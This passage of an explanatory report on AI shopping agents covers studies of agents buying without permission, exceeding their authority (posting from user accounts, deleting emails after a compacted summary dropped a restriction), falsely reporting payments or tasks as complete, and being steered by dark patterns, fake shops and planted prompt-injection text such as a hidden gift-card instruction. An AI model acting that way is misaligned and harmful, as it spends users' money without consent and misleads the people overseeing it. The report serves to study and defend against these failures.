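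For the main experiment, the researchers created 500 versions of the results page in each of the eight categories. They shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product *j* a score *U*, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent chooses it is

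P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

The researchers assigned the changes at random, so the estimates measure the effect of each change rather than the tendency of better products to have better labels. The table shows how each change affects a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The rows for price and position apply the study's published coefficients to this product.

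| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Moves from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models preferred cheaper products with better ratings, but the shop's endorsement and the position on the page could outweigh the price. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller whose product gained the "Overall Pick" label could charge 92% more without losing sales. If the same held for headphones, the agent would be as likely to buy a pair for $144 with the label as the same pair for $75 without it. Both prices are within the user's $150 budget, so a budget check would allow either purchase.

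The models also favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 preferred the first. Based on the coefficients, it would choose the top-left product 37% of the time if all eight were identical, compared with 12.5% if position had no effect. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the two middle columns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right.

More specific instructions help only partly. When the researchers told the agents to ignore position, it affected their choices almost as much as before. When the researchers also told them to prioritize price, the agents became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but still favoured some positions. Avoiding web pages doesn't help much either. The researchers repeated the test with a plain text list, like one a shop might send through a programming interface, and the order of the list and the labels still affected the choice.

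The agent in ACES can't open a product page, read reviews or compare shops, any of which might correct a poor first choice. The study also has no human comparison group, although earlier research has found that people, too, favour products near the top of a page and those with a shop's endorsement. Sellers in ACES don't try to influence the agent, except in one experiment with rewritten product descriptions. Microsoft has tested deliberate manipulation in a simulated marketplace.

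The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently to these factors. A later poster with the same title, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It describes the same general pattern, in which position effects differ between models, and models penalize sponsored products and strongly prefer those the platform promotes. The poster gives no effect sizes.

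An update can also change which products an agent tends to pick without the user knowing. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. A user who repeated an old request after the update could have received a different product, even though the shop had not changed.

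## Why do agents buy without being asked, or spend more than they were allowed?

Agents rarely pay a price that is visibly above the user's limit. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) offered 16 models a suitable product at 20% over the stated limit, and they bought it in only 0.4% of cases. Most overspending therefore probably happens because the agent doesn't have the final total, has lost track of the limit, or fails to detect that an earlier payment went through. Unrequested purchases are harder to explain this way, because an agent can have full details of a purchase and still be wrong about whether the user allowed it.

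An agent that adds up a bill wrongly makes an error of competence, since it tries to follow its instructions and fails. An agent that buys headphones when the user asked for a comparison may instead misjudge its authority, doing what it set out to do without the user's agreement. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) similarly distinguishes failures of capability from goal-directed actions that the user did not intend. Better models should make fewer errors of competence, but it is less clear that they will judge their authority better.

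| Cause | How it could affect the headphones order | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The request leaves something out | The agent buys a non-returnable pair without asking | Shopping experiment |
| The agent reads its permission too broadly | The user says "sort out my headphones" and the agent orders a pair | Experiments, mostly outside shopping |
| Instructions conflict | A saved setting allows purchases, but today's request is for a comparison | Inferred from incidents |
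| The agent misses the step that commits money | It presses a button and the shop charges a saved card | Inferred from incidents |
| The total rises after selection | $149 becomes $171 at checkout | Incidents, frequency unknown |
| A timeout leads to a second order | The agent buys two pairs | Experiments with simulated services |
| The agent loses an early limit | It keeps shopping but no longer has the $150 limit | Experiments with other limits, inferred for budgets |

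### The request leaves something out

The instruction "Buy wireless headphones for under $150" leaves open whether the agent may buy a pair that can't be returned. The agent can ask or decide for itself. Developers have a reason to discourage questions, since an agent that checks everything saves the user little work. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) uses a prompt for shopping agents that caps the number of optional questions and includes a warning that each one takes the shopper's time and attention.

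Shimizu and colleagues tested how far agents go without asking. They based their cases on real shoppers' reviews, starting with a product that suited the shopper in every respect, then changing one or two details, such as the return policy or the evidence about fit. Fifteen people acted as the shopper and chose whether the agent should buy automatically, ask first, or not buy in each case.

People chose "ask first" about half the time, but the models chose it 4% of the time. Depending on the model, agents bought the product in 39% to 87% of the cases where the person had not allowed an automatic purchase. Even when every detail was favourable, people chose automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 judgments and wanted the agent to ask first in 33.

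The prompt pushed the models towards buying by stating that the user had delegated the purchase and did not want to hear from the agent unless truly necessary. When told to buy only if certain, the models almost never bought a product whose evidence was missing or contradictory, but when told just to buy the best match, they held back in about 60% of such cases. The fifteen people disagreed a good deal with each other, so these percentages don't show how often real users would object.

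In 60% of the purchases they made on weak evidence, the models had marked the evidence as missing or conflicting. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which a shopping agent rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and must ask for details if the rating reaches a threshold. The results from Shimizu and colleagues suggest that requiring the agent to ask matters at least as much as the rating.

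An agent can't always find out what a shopper wants by asking. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that shoppers often start without complete preferences and can't easily answer questions about product features. Someone who has never compared headphones may not know whether they want noise cancellation until the agent explains it or shows them examples.

### Permission for a task becomes permission for every step

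A user who says "handle this" may have one result in mind, while the agent has to take many steps to reach it. The user would want to decide on some of those steps separately, such as sending a message or paying. Mint offers this explanation for Muse's unwanted keyboard pickup, but notes that the user's screenshots don't establish the cause and that doing so would take a log or an explanation from Meta.

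Experiments provide better evidence. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 44 documented incidents into 286 test tasks. In one, the user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts a reply from the user's account. Every task can be completed within the user's instructions, but no technical barrier stops the agent from exceeding them.

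Four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Only 34 of the tasks involve online shopping, and all of them were based on cases where an agent had already exceeded its authority, so ordinary purchases probably go wrong less often. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing the task, and in 21.6% of the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevented the errors. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked and overstepped, it first asked only after its first unauthorized action.

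*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and an easier, unauthorized shortcut. In finance and e-commerce tasks, the models took at least one unauthorized action in 40.3% of runs. The most common violation across the whole test was looking at data the task didn't require, so the 40.3% figure is a poor estimate of how often agents would spend money without permission.

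Agents' stated reasons show that they sometimes treat a user's request as permission for more than the user asked. *ScamWorld* (2026) tests web agents on simulated fraudulent sites. Of the 354 deceived agents that voiced a concern, 317 cited the user's request as their reason for going ahead, and some treated a spending limit as approval of unexpected fees. Many agents that detected the fraud argued that the same request did not authorize the site's terms. After raising a concern, agents still went ahead in 23% of the cases involving payments, but in fewer than 1% of those involving credentials, card details or wallet access.

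Some agents have not made a purchase that would have helped them. In *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not subscribe when an article was behind a paywall. They gave the user the headline or pointed to free content instead. The test had only two such tasks, and the models are now old.

### Instructions conflict

Andrew Lee of Tasklet told CBS News that failures like the $30,000 speaking slot can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. Zhang and colleagues describe two such conflicts. A user may set incompatible goals without ranking them, or a standing setting may contradict the current request. For example, a user who once told the agent to replace worn-out electronics without asking might now want only a comparison of headphones. The agent has to decide which instruction to follow, and buying a pair can look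 like the more complete answer.

There is little direct evidence that conflicting instructions cause unwanted purchases. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious text. But the comparison doesn't separate conflicting instructions from the other ordinary pressures, which include vague requests and misleading circumstances. For purchases, the explanation still rests mainly on Lee's general remark.

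### The agent misses the step that commits money

An agent that must ask before it buys also has to identify which click completes the purchase. *Morae* (2025) reproduces a safety prompt for browser agents that requires confirmation before the final step of a purchase, but not before adding items to a cart. This rule is easy to follow when the last button says "Place order", but harder when a shop has the user's card and address on file and offers a button that skips the cart.

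Operator ordered eggs without asking the user to confirm, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't settle why. Operator may not have recognised the step as a purchase, or it may have misjudged its authority by treating the request for the cheapest eggs as permission to buy them.

Agents can also be wrong about whether they have paid. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes one run in which an agent clicked "Pay", didn't check the next page, and claimed to see a message that the payment was complete. The browser still showed the payment form. An agent that made the opposite mistake, believing that a completed payment had failed, could pay twice.

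### The total rises after selection

An agent usually chooses a product by its listed price, but shipping and tax may appear only after it enters an address. A free trial can turn into a paid subscription weeks later, and a bank may convert a foreign price at a worse rate than the agent assumed.

In the headphones example, most models would probably stop at $171 if they compared that total with the limit. Shimizu and colleagues made this easy by telling the agent how the price compared with the limit. On a real site, the agent has to find the final total and check it against the limit again. Operator evidently lost track of the total in the egg order, since it reported much less than the actual charge.

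*ComboShoppingBench* checks baskets against the right figure, the amount payable after coupons and delivery fees. We don't know how often agents in real shops overspend because they check a price from before those adjustments. A missing total doesn't always lead to a bad purchase. In the resort example from *Get In, Decide, Prove*, the agent could decline the offer without working out the full cost because the cancellation rule was clearly stated.

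Agents can also spend more than the user would like while staying within the limit. In Shimizu and colleagues' test, when the instructions gave the models more freedom, they were about as willing to buy at 90% of the limit as at 12%. With a $150 limit, an agent like this would be about as willing to spend $135 as $18. A user who meant $150 as an absolute maximum may still have wanted the agent to ask before spending nearly all of it.

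### A timeout leads to a second order

Suppose an agent sends a shop an order for a $139 pair of headphones and gets no reply. The order may never have arrived, or the shop may have taken the payment and its reply got lost. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases. If it gives up, the user may get no headphones, and if it tries again, the user may get two pairs.

Checking the order history helps when the first order has already gone through. But if the shop is still processing that order, the history may not show it yet. The agent then orders again, and both orders go through.

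An idempotency key solves this problem if the shop supports it and the agent uses it correctly. It is a unique code for one intended order, and it works as follows:

1. The buyer's software creates the key and sends it with the order.
2. The shop processes the order and stores the key with the result.
3. If no reply arrives, the software sends the order again with the same key.
4. The shop recognises the key and returns the first result instead of charging the card again.

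A deliberate second order needs a new key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time period. An agent that retries in the next period gets a new key and may buy twice, but if the user wants a second pair within the same period, the shop will treat the order as a repeat.

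*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on tasks such as billing customers and sending emails, with instructions that every action happen exactly once. The table shows how often the six strongest models duplicated an action.

| What went wrong | Duplicates |
|---|---|
| The action went through, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The first request was still in progress when the agent saw a timeout | 56% |
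| The network delivered the same request twice | 74% |

In the last case, the agent receives no error, so it has no reason to check. These high rates come mainly from services that did not accept idempotency keys. The simulated billing service did accept them, and where keys were available, the strongest models produced duplicates in only 1.5% of the runs with faults that could cause one. When Li made every service accept keys in a further experiment with four models, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

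A payment through a programming interface that supports keys is therefore fairly safe from duplication. A browser agent that presses "Place order" usually can't add a key, so it depends on the shop's page to detect a repeated order. Muse's double hotel booking looks like a failure of this kind, but the published account doesn't establish what happened between the agent and the hotel's system. The user may not get a warning either, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

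Models can also choose the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key next to an extra one. Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was described as "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. It would be safer for ordinary software to keep the key and attach it to every retry, so that the model doesn't have to choose.

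### The agent loses an early limit

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session gets close to that limit, many agents replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a process developers call compaction. If the summary includes "find headphones" but leaves out "don't buy anything yet", the agent continues the task with no record of the restriction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction* with an agent that was supposed to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

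How often summaries drop a user's limit varies a lot. In a larger test by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept about 81% of users' constraints. Part of the gap may be due to the test design, since Wang and colleagues inserted most of their instructions into long, unrelated conversations. The results also depend on which model writes the summary.

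In the real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build but 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. If shopping is similar, a summary may be more likely to keep "under $150" than "don't buy anything yet". Neither study tested a shopping budget. A single headphones order is unlikely to fill the model's memory, so the risk is greater for agents that run for days. Wang and colleagues found that software keeps over 90% of the user's restrictions when it stores them separately from the summary.

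### Would stronger models solve the problem?

Stronger models make fewer errors of competence. Li's test included three faults that an agent could resolve by immediately checking what had gone through: lost replies, misleading error messages and half-finished batches. Across these three, GPT-4.1 duplicated an action in 83% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. But even a stronger model can't see an order that the shop hasn't recorded yet, and when the first request was still in progress, Astra produced duplicates in 25% of runs, the best result of any model.

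Models show much less sign of progress on errors about what they are authorized to do. The table uses results from Shimizu and colleagues to show how often several generations of models bought a product when the person had not allowed an automatic purchase. It gives results for each model without any personal rules and with a short list of the person's rules, such as asking first if an item is non-returnable.

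| Model | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84% | 37% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 61% | 19% |

Without rules, newer models were not consistently more cautious, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did clearly worse than its predecessor. With rules, every newer model did better than the older one in its line. This suggests that models are getting better at following a user's written limits, but not reliably better at guessing unwritten ones. The researchers derived the rules from the test cases, so the improvement may be smaller for new purchases. The rules also made agents too cautious at times, raising the share of permitted purchases they failed to make from 15% to 36%.

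Cao and colleagues found that more capable models overstepped more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of tasks and overstepped in 57% of runs, while Llama 4 Maverick completed 27% and overstepped in 3%. But a model that gives up early has fewer chances to do anything unauthorized. Task selection may also have affected the ranking. The researchers kept a task only if Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama 3.3 70B overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs between them, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B later had the highest overstepping rate, at 60.5%. The stronger models could often have avoided overstepping, because 86% of the tasks analysed had at least one run that completed the task without it.

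In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents that completed more tasks were neither more nor less likely to exceed their authority. Longer reasoning barely changed the overall rate at which agents exceeded their authority, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

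## Can sellers and scammers steer what an agent buys?

Sellers and criminals can exploit the same weaknesses that lead agents to overspend or buy the wrong product when no one is misleading them. For example, if an agent doesn't recheck the total, a shop can add fees unnoticed. Outside influence takes four main forms. A seller can use ordinary persuasion in a product listing, or design a page so that buyers agree to things they don't want. A criminal can set up a fake shop, or use prompt injection, which means planting text that an agent takes for an instruction. The table applies each form to the request for wireless headphones under $150, again with invented prices.

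| Influence | What the agent does | Kind of purchase | Would a person have noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion in a listing | Buys a $144 "bestseller" although a similar pair costs $99 | Within the request, but poor value | Perhaps, though such claims work on people too |
| Deceptive page design | Leaves a pre-ticked warranty in the cart and pays $171 | Mistaken (overspend) | Often not |
| Fake shop | Pays $89 for a pair that never arrives | Mistaken (seller) | Possibly, from an odd web address or payment method |
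| Prompt injection | Adds a gift card for a stranger to the order | Unauthorized | Not from the page if the text is hidden, but a full list of items should show it |

### Persuasion and the first offer

Retailers have a growing reason to learn what influences an agent's choices. The British retailer John Lewis said in September 2026 that searches from AI agents had risen to 2.5%, from 0.3% a year earlier, according to Reuters' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026). In the ACES mock shop, a label or a better position on the page could outweigh price in an agent's choice of product.

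Sellers may soon have their own agents, which can answer questions and make offers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues simulated such a market at Microsoft. Each customer's agent looks for a restaurant that serves one to three particular dishes and has one or two amenities, such as parking. It searches a directory, messages the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one. A second version uses contractors instead of restaurants. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

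The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price paid. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the items, and one that misses any requirement is worth nothing. If the dishes cost $10 on average and the agent pays $9, the customer gains $11. If the customer required parking and the restaurant has none, the customer loses the $9.

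Every model chose the first offer it received 60–100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers the most, chose the first contractor to reply in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. An agent like this might buy headphones for $149 from the fastest seller when another was about to offer the same pair for $99. Both prices are under $150, so the user might never find out. A person could easily make the same choice, but no human buyers took part, so we can't tell whether the agents did worse than people would.

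Agents got worse results when they had more sellers to choose from. When the directory returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted one of their early offers. The researchers had set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual setting.

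The researchers then had some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented customer numbers and warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid the dishonest businesses more often. Some models spent all their fake money on scams under some attacks, but the best ones did not, although a Yahoo Tech headline listed in OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* made the claim about the agents in general.

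These models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations. The preference for first offers also matters less in today's shops, where an agent usually sees many prices on one page, but it could matter much more if shops start to negotiate through agents.

### Deceptive page design

A dark pattern is an interface design that tricks people into unwanted choices. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tests how well dark patterns work on web agents, using 600 tasks on websites generated for the test and 100 on saved copies of real websites. In a typical task, the user asks for a bouquet under $30 and the shop has preselected premium shipping. The agent can always avoid the trick and still complete the task.

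The tricks worked on agents in 55–79% of attempts, depending on the agent and the set of websites. They worked on people in 31% of attempts on the generated sites and 33% on the real ones. The 200 human participants had the same instructions as the agents and no warning about the tricks. Without the tricks, the agents completed almost every task on the generated sites, so the tasks weren't too hard for them.

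The table shows how often each type of design worked on the generated sites, as a range across six agents built on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3.

| Design | Example | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A paid extra that the shop has already selected | 50–86% | 55% |
| Urgency | A countdown timer | 50–88% | 23% |
| Misdirection | A question with a confusing double negative | 47–66% | 23% |
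| Social proof | A notice about how many people are viewing the item | 60–94% | 18% |
| Obstruction | A pop-up that hides the information needed to compare prices | 86–100% | 44% |
| Forced action | A demand to create an account, which the buyer can get around | 46–72% | 34% |

Sneaking is the most direct way to make a buyer overspend. It works when the buyer does nothing, so an agent has to notice the extra item and remove it. More than half of the people fell for it too. The agent based on o3 did slightly better than the people. A hidden subscription can be even harder to spot, because the first charge may be exactly what the user expected.

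People were much better than agents at ignoring social proof. The tricks that worked didn't always cost the user money. In one case, an agent had to choose between two air fryers, both priced at $882.90, and picked the one that the shop deceptively claimed to have reduced from $1,669.99.

Social proof swayed Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87.5% of attempts here, yet the model mostly resisted false claims of popularity in Microsoft's marketplace, probably because the restaurant customers there had specific requirements and wanted the lowest price. A request for "the best air fryer" gives the agent far fewer criteria, so a popularity claim can determine which one it picks. If this is right, users can make an agent harder to sway by telling it exactly what to look for.

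These rates don't measure how often agents get tricked in ordinary shopping, because every page in the main test contained a trick. The software that generated the artificial sites also got feedback on whether each one had fooled an agent. That feedback doesn't explain most of the effect, since the rates on real sites were only a little lower, at 55–71%. Some of the tricks were designed to get personal data or notification sign-ups, not money.

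Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to trick. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the tricks worked in 38.5% of attempts on the smallest model and 73.7% on the largest. But the smallest model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so in about half of its attempts it neither finished the task nor fell for the trick. Some of the increase is probably because larger models more often get far enough to encounter the trick. However, GPT-5 was slightly better at resisting the tricks than the older GPT-4o.

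There is better evidence that extra reasoning can make an agent easier to trick. When a pop-up urged the buyer to secure one of the air fryers before it sold out, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed it as "classic marketing" and bought a different air fryer. With a much larger allowance for reasoning, it closed the pop-up again but later decided the promotion could be a sign of a worthwhile product, and bought the promoted air fryer. Across the test, the larger allowance raised the tricks' success rate against Gemini from 37.6% to 71.2%, but more reasoning made no clear difference for o3.

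### Fake shops

A fake shop can appear to meet every requirement the user gave. For example, it might list wireless headphones at $89, in stock, with free delivery, and the agent has no reason to reject them unless it also checks who is selling them. The user may lose the money and expose their card details.

Ask Silver, a scam-detection service, found fraudulent websites imitating established British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations, according to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine. A person who gets such a recommendation can still look at the site before paying, but loses that chance when a browser agent buys from its own search results.

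People can catch some fake shops with simple checks. ConsumerAffairs passes on advice from the US Federal Trade Commission to search for the seller's name with words such as "scam" or "complaint" and to read reviews from several sources. A seller that accepts only gift cards, wire transfers or cryptocurrency is suspicious. An encrypted connection is little evidence that a shop is real, since fraudulent sites can have one too.

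An agent could do all of this in seconds, but the agents in *ScamWorld* sometimes failed to act on what they found.

The payments industry has put more effort into verifying agents for shops than into verifying shops for buyers. The Green Sheet reports that PayPal automatically enrolled millions of its existing merchants to accept purchases through AI services, treating membership of its platform as a sign that they were legitimate. This should keep out brand-new sites, but the protection depends on how well PayPal vetted its merchants.

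### Prompt injection

A language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream, so it can mistake part of the page for an instruction. A seller or scammer can plant instructions there, sometimes in text that is invisible on the screen. A human shopper probably wouldn't obey those instructions even if they saw them.

The security company Palo Alto Networks describes a scenario in which an agent visits a discount site to look for coupons, and hidden text there gets it to add a $100 gift card for the attacker to the user's order. If the shopping app shows only a total, the user may take the extra for tax or fees and approve it. With a $139 pair of headphones, the total would be $239, which most users would question, but a smaller gift card could easily go unnoticed. The company, which sells protection against such attacks, developed the scenario with the help of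 AI models and doesn't present it as a real case.

In tests on Microsoft's marketplace, Bansal and colleagues planted two kinds of instruction in a restaurant's description. One told agents to choose the restaurant, and the other posed as an emergency warning about its competitors. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, these attacks often redirected every payment to the dishonest restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable to the emergency warning in the restaurant market.

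Models from roughly the same period differed strikingly, but these agents read only short descriptions in a closed market. A browser agent reads whole pages, reviews and sometimes emails, any of which could contain planted text. Attackers can also adjust their text after a failed attempt, which the dishonest restaurants could not do.

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, from 2026, outside this market. The models still sometimes exceeded their authority when someone had planted malicious text, but few of the tasks involved shopping, and the text may not have caused every failure.

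### The banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, six banks warned in a joint paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, that shopping agents could increase fraud, scams and disputed payments. The banks were NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the paper says consumers worry that agents may buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to scammers, and are unsure who would help them. The banks also warn that criminals could impersonate both merchants and agents.

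Some of the banks' concerns are about the companies that provide the agents. An agent might ask for a customer's card details and type them into websites, or steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker protection. The provider might also earn a higher commission on one product, or spend less on computing if the agent considers fewer options, and either could affect what the agent recommends, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). A user would find this hard to detect because the shop's page would look normal.

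The banks want providers to disclose when an agent is involved in a purchase, how it makes decisions and which options are sponsored. They also call for a dispute process that involves every company in the chain. But their principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports that the group plans a second paper on how to put them into practice. Meanwhile, payment and financial technology companies are pressing ahead with the technology, Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*

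The banks' warning describes possible harms, and press accounts of it give no count of fraud cases. The banks also have a commercial interest, since they issue cards and compete with other ways to pay. But they are right that stablecoin payments have weaker protection, because no card issuer can reverse them.

### Which defences work against which tricks

The simplest defence is to warn the agent. Cuvin and colleagues gave four agents definitions and examples of deceptive designs and told them to avoid such designs. This reduced the designs' success rate by only 12% on average. The agents sometimes recognised a deceptive design but went along with it because they judged the step necessary or helpful.

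A separate monitoring model helped more. It examined each page and alerted the agent to any deceptive elements. The tricks' success rate fell by 28.6% on average, and the agents completed 58.3% of tasks, up from 23.4%. The monitor worked well against urgency and social proof, but agents with a monitor did worse on misdirection than those with only a written warning. Overall, the tricks still worked in about half of attempts. The agent could ignore the monitor's advice. A monitor that could block clicks might work better, but it might also stop some legitimate purchases.

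Developers can also train models to resist manipulation. GPT-4.1 was much harder to mislead than GPT-4o in Microsoft's marketplace, whatever OpenAI changed between them. But it still preferred the first offer, so an agent that resists false claims may still not compare offers carefully.

An allow-list restricts the agent to approved shops and doesn't depend on the model's judgment. It should block most fake shops and keep the agent away from unknown sites that could contain planted text. But an approved shop can still pre-tick a warranty, and an approved marketplace can host dishonest sellers or reviews with hidden instructions. An allow-list also rules out small shops that nobody has vetted. The banks list restrictions on agents' access to shopping platforms as a risk to consumer choice, so they might object to a very short list.

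Keeping card data out of the model's view, as Meta says it does with Muse, protects against theft because an agent can't reveal a card number it has never seen, whatever instructions a page contains. But the agent can still place a bad order with a card that the shop has on file, as Operator did when it bought the eggs.

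## Do approval prompts stop unwanted purchases?

An approval prompt stops an unwanted purchase only if it appears before the agent pays, shows what is wrong with the order, and the user notices. The share of unwanted purchases that prompts stop is therefore

S = a × d × n

Here *a* is the share of unwanted purchases that trigger a prompt, *d* is the share of those prompts that show the problem, and *n* is the share of visible problems that users notice. If *a* is 94%, *d* is 90% and *n* is 50%, prompts stop 42% of unwanted purchases. Prompting for every unwanted purchase would raise that to only 45%, while getting users to notice 90% of visible problems would raise it to 76%. The 94% comes from an OpenAI test of how often an agent asked before it acted. The other two numbers are invented, because there is much less evidence about what prompts leave out and what users miss.

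### Who decides when to ask

In one design, used by OpenAI's Operator, the model decides when to ask for approval. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes instructions that Johann Rehberger obtained from the product. They told Operator to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as submitting a purchase. The approval prompt therefore depended on the model's judgment, which failed in the egg order.

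Operator had another protection, called watch mode. On certain sites, such as email services, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). Fowler had walked away from his computer when Operator bought the eggs, so watch mode either didn't cover Instacart or failed.

In the other design, software outside the model withholds the payment until the user approves. ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The card network creates the payment token only after that check. If the model fails to request approval, whether by mistake or because of text on a web page, it has no token to pay with.

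However, this block covers only payments through the wallet. If the user has also logged the agent in to a shop that keeps a card on file, whether the agent asks before ordering there could again depend on the model.

It is less clear which design Meta's Muse uses. In Inside Retail's *Who makes the cut when Meta’s Muse AI goes shopping?*, Karl Winther of Kogan, an Australian retailer that works with Meta, says that "nothing is purchased without [the user's] approval". Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) likens ChatGPT Wallet's face or fingerprint check to how Muse works. Neither remark comes from Meta or shows that software enforces the approval. If the Meta employee's account of the Airbnb booking is right, at least one way of paying through Muse had no working block.

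Users of Amazon's automatic buying approve a rule once, in advance, rather than each payment. The law may or may not treat that approval as consent to the later payment.

### How often the model asks

OpenAI first tested Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts like those it expected from users, including purchases and email tasks. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food delivery order. Operator's system card doesn't report how many of the 100 tasks were purchases, so we can't calculate an error rate for purchases.

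In OpenAI's test of 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. If the two figures are comparable, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were asked about (0.90 ÷ 0.92). That seems optimistic, and the system card doesn't describe a test with users that would support it.

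In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, and repeated the test. The new version asked for approval in 94% of cases overall and in 100% of those involving financial transactions (OpenAI, 2025). The second figure matters more for shopping, but OpenAI's system card doesn't include the number of transactions behind it. The test's 607 tasks fall into 20 categories, an average of about 30 each. An agent that asked in 30 cases out of 30 could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Both versions of Operator are now old, so the results may not apply to current agents.

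These percentages also don't account for unnecessary prompts. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, even though its users would probably soon stop reading the prompts.

Even a low miss rate adds up over many purchases. If an agent skips the prompt with probability *m* each time, the chance of at least one skipped prompt in *k* purchases is

1 − (1 − m)^k

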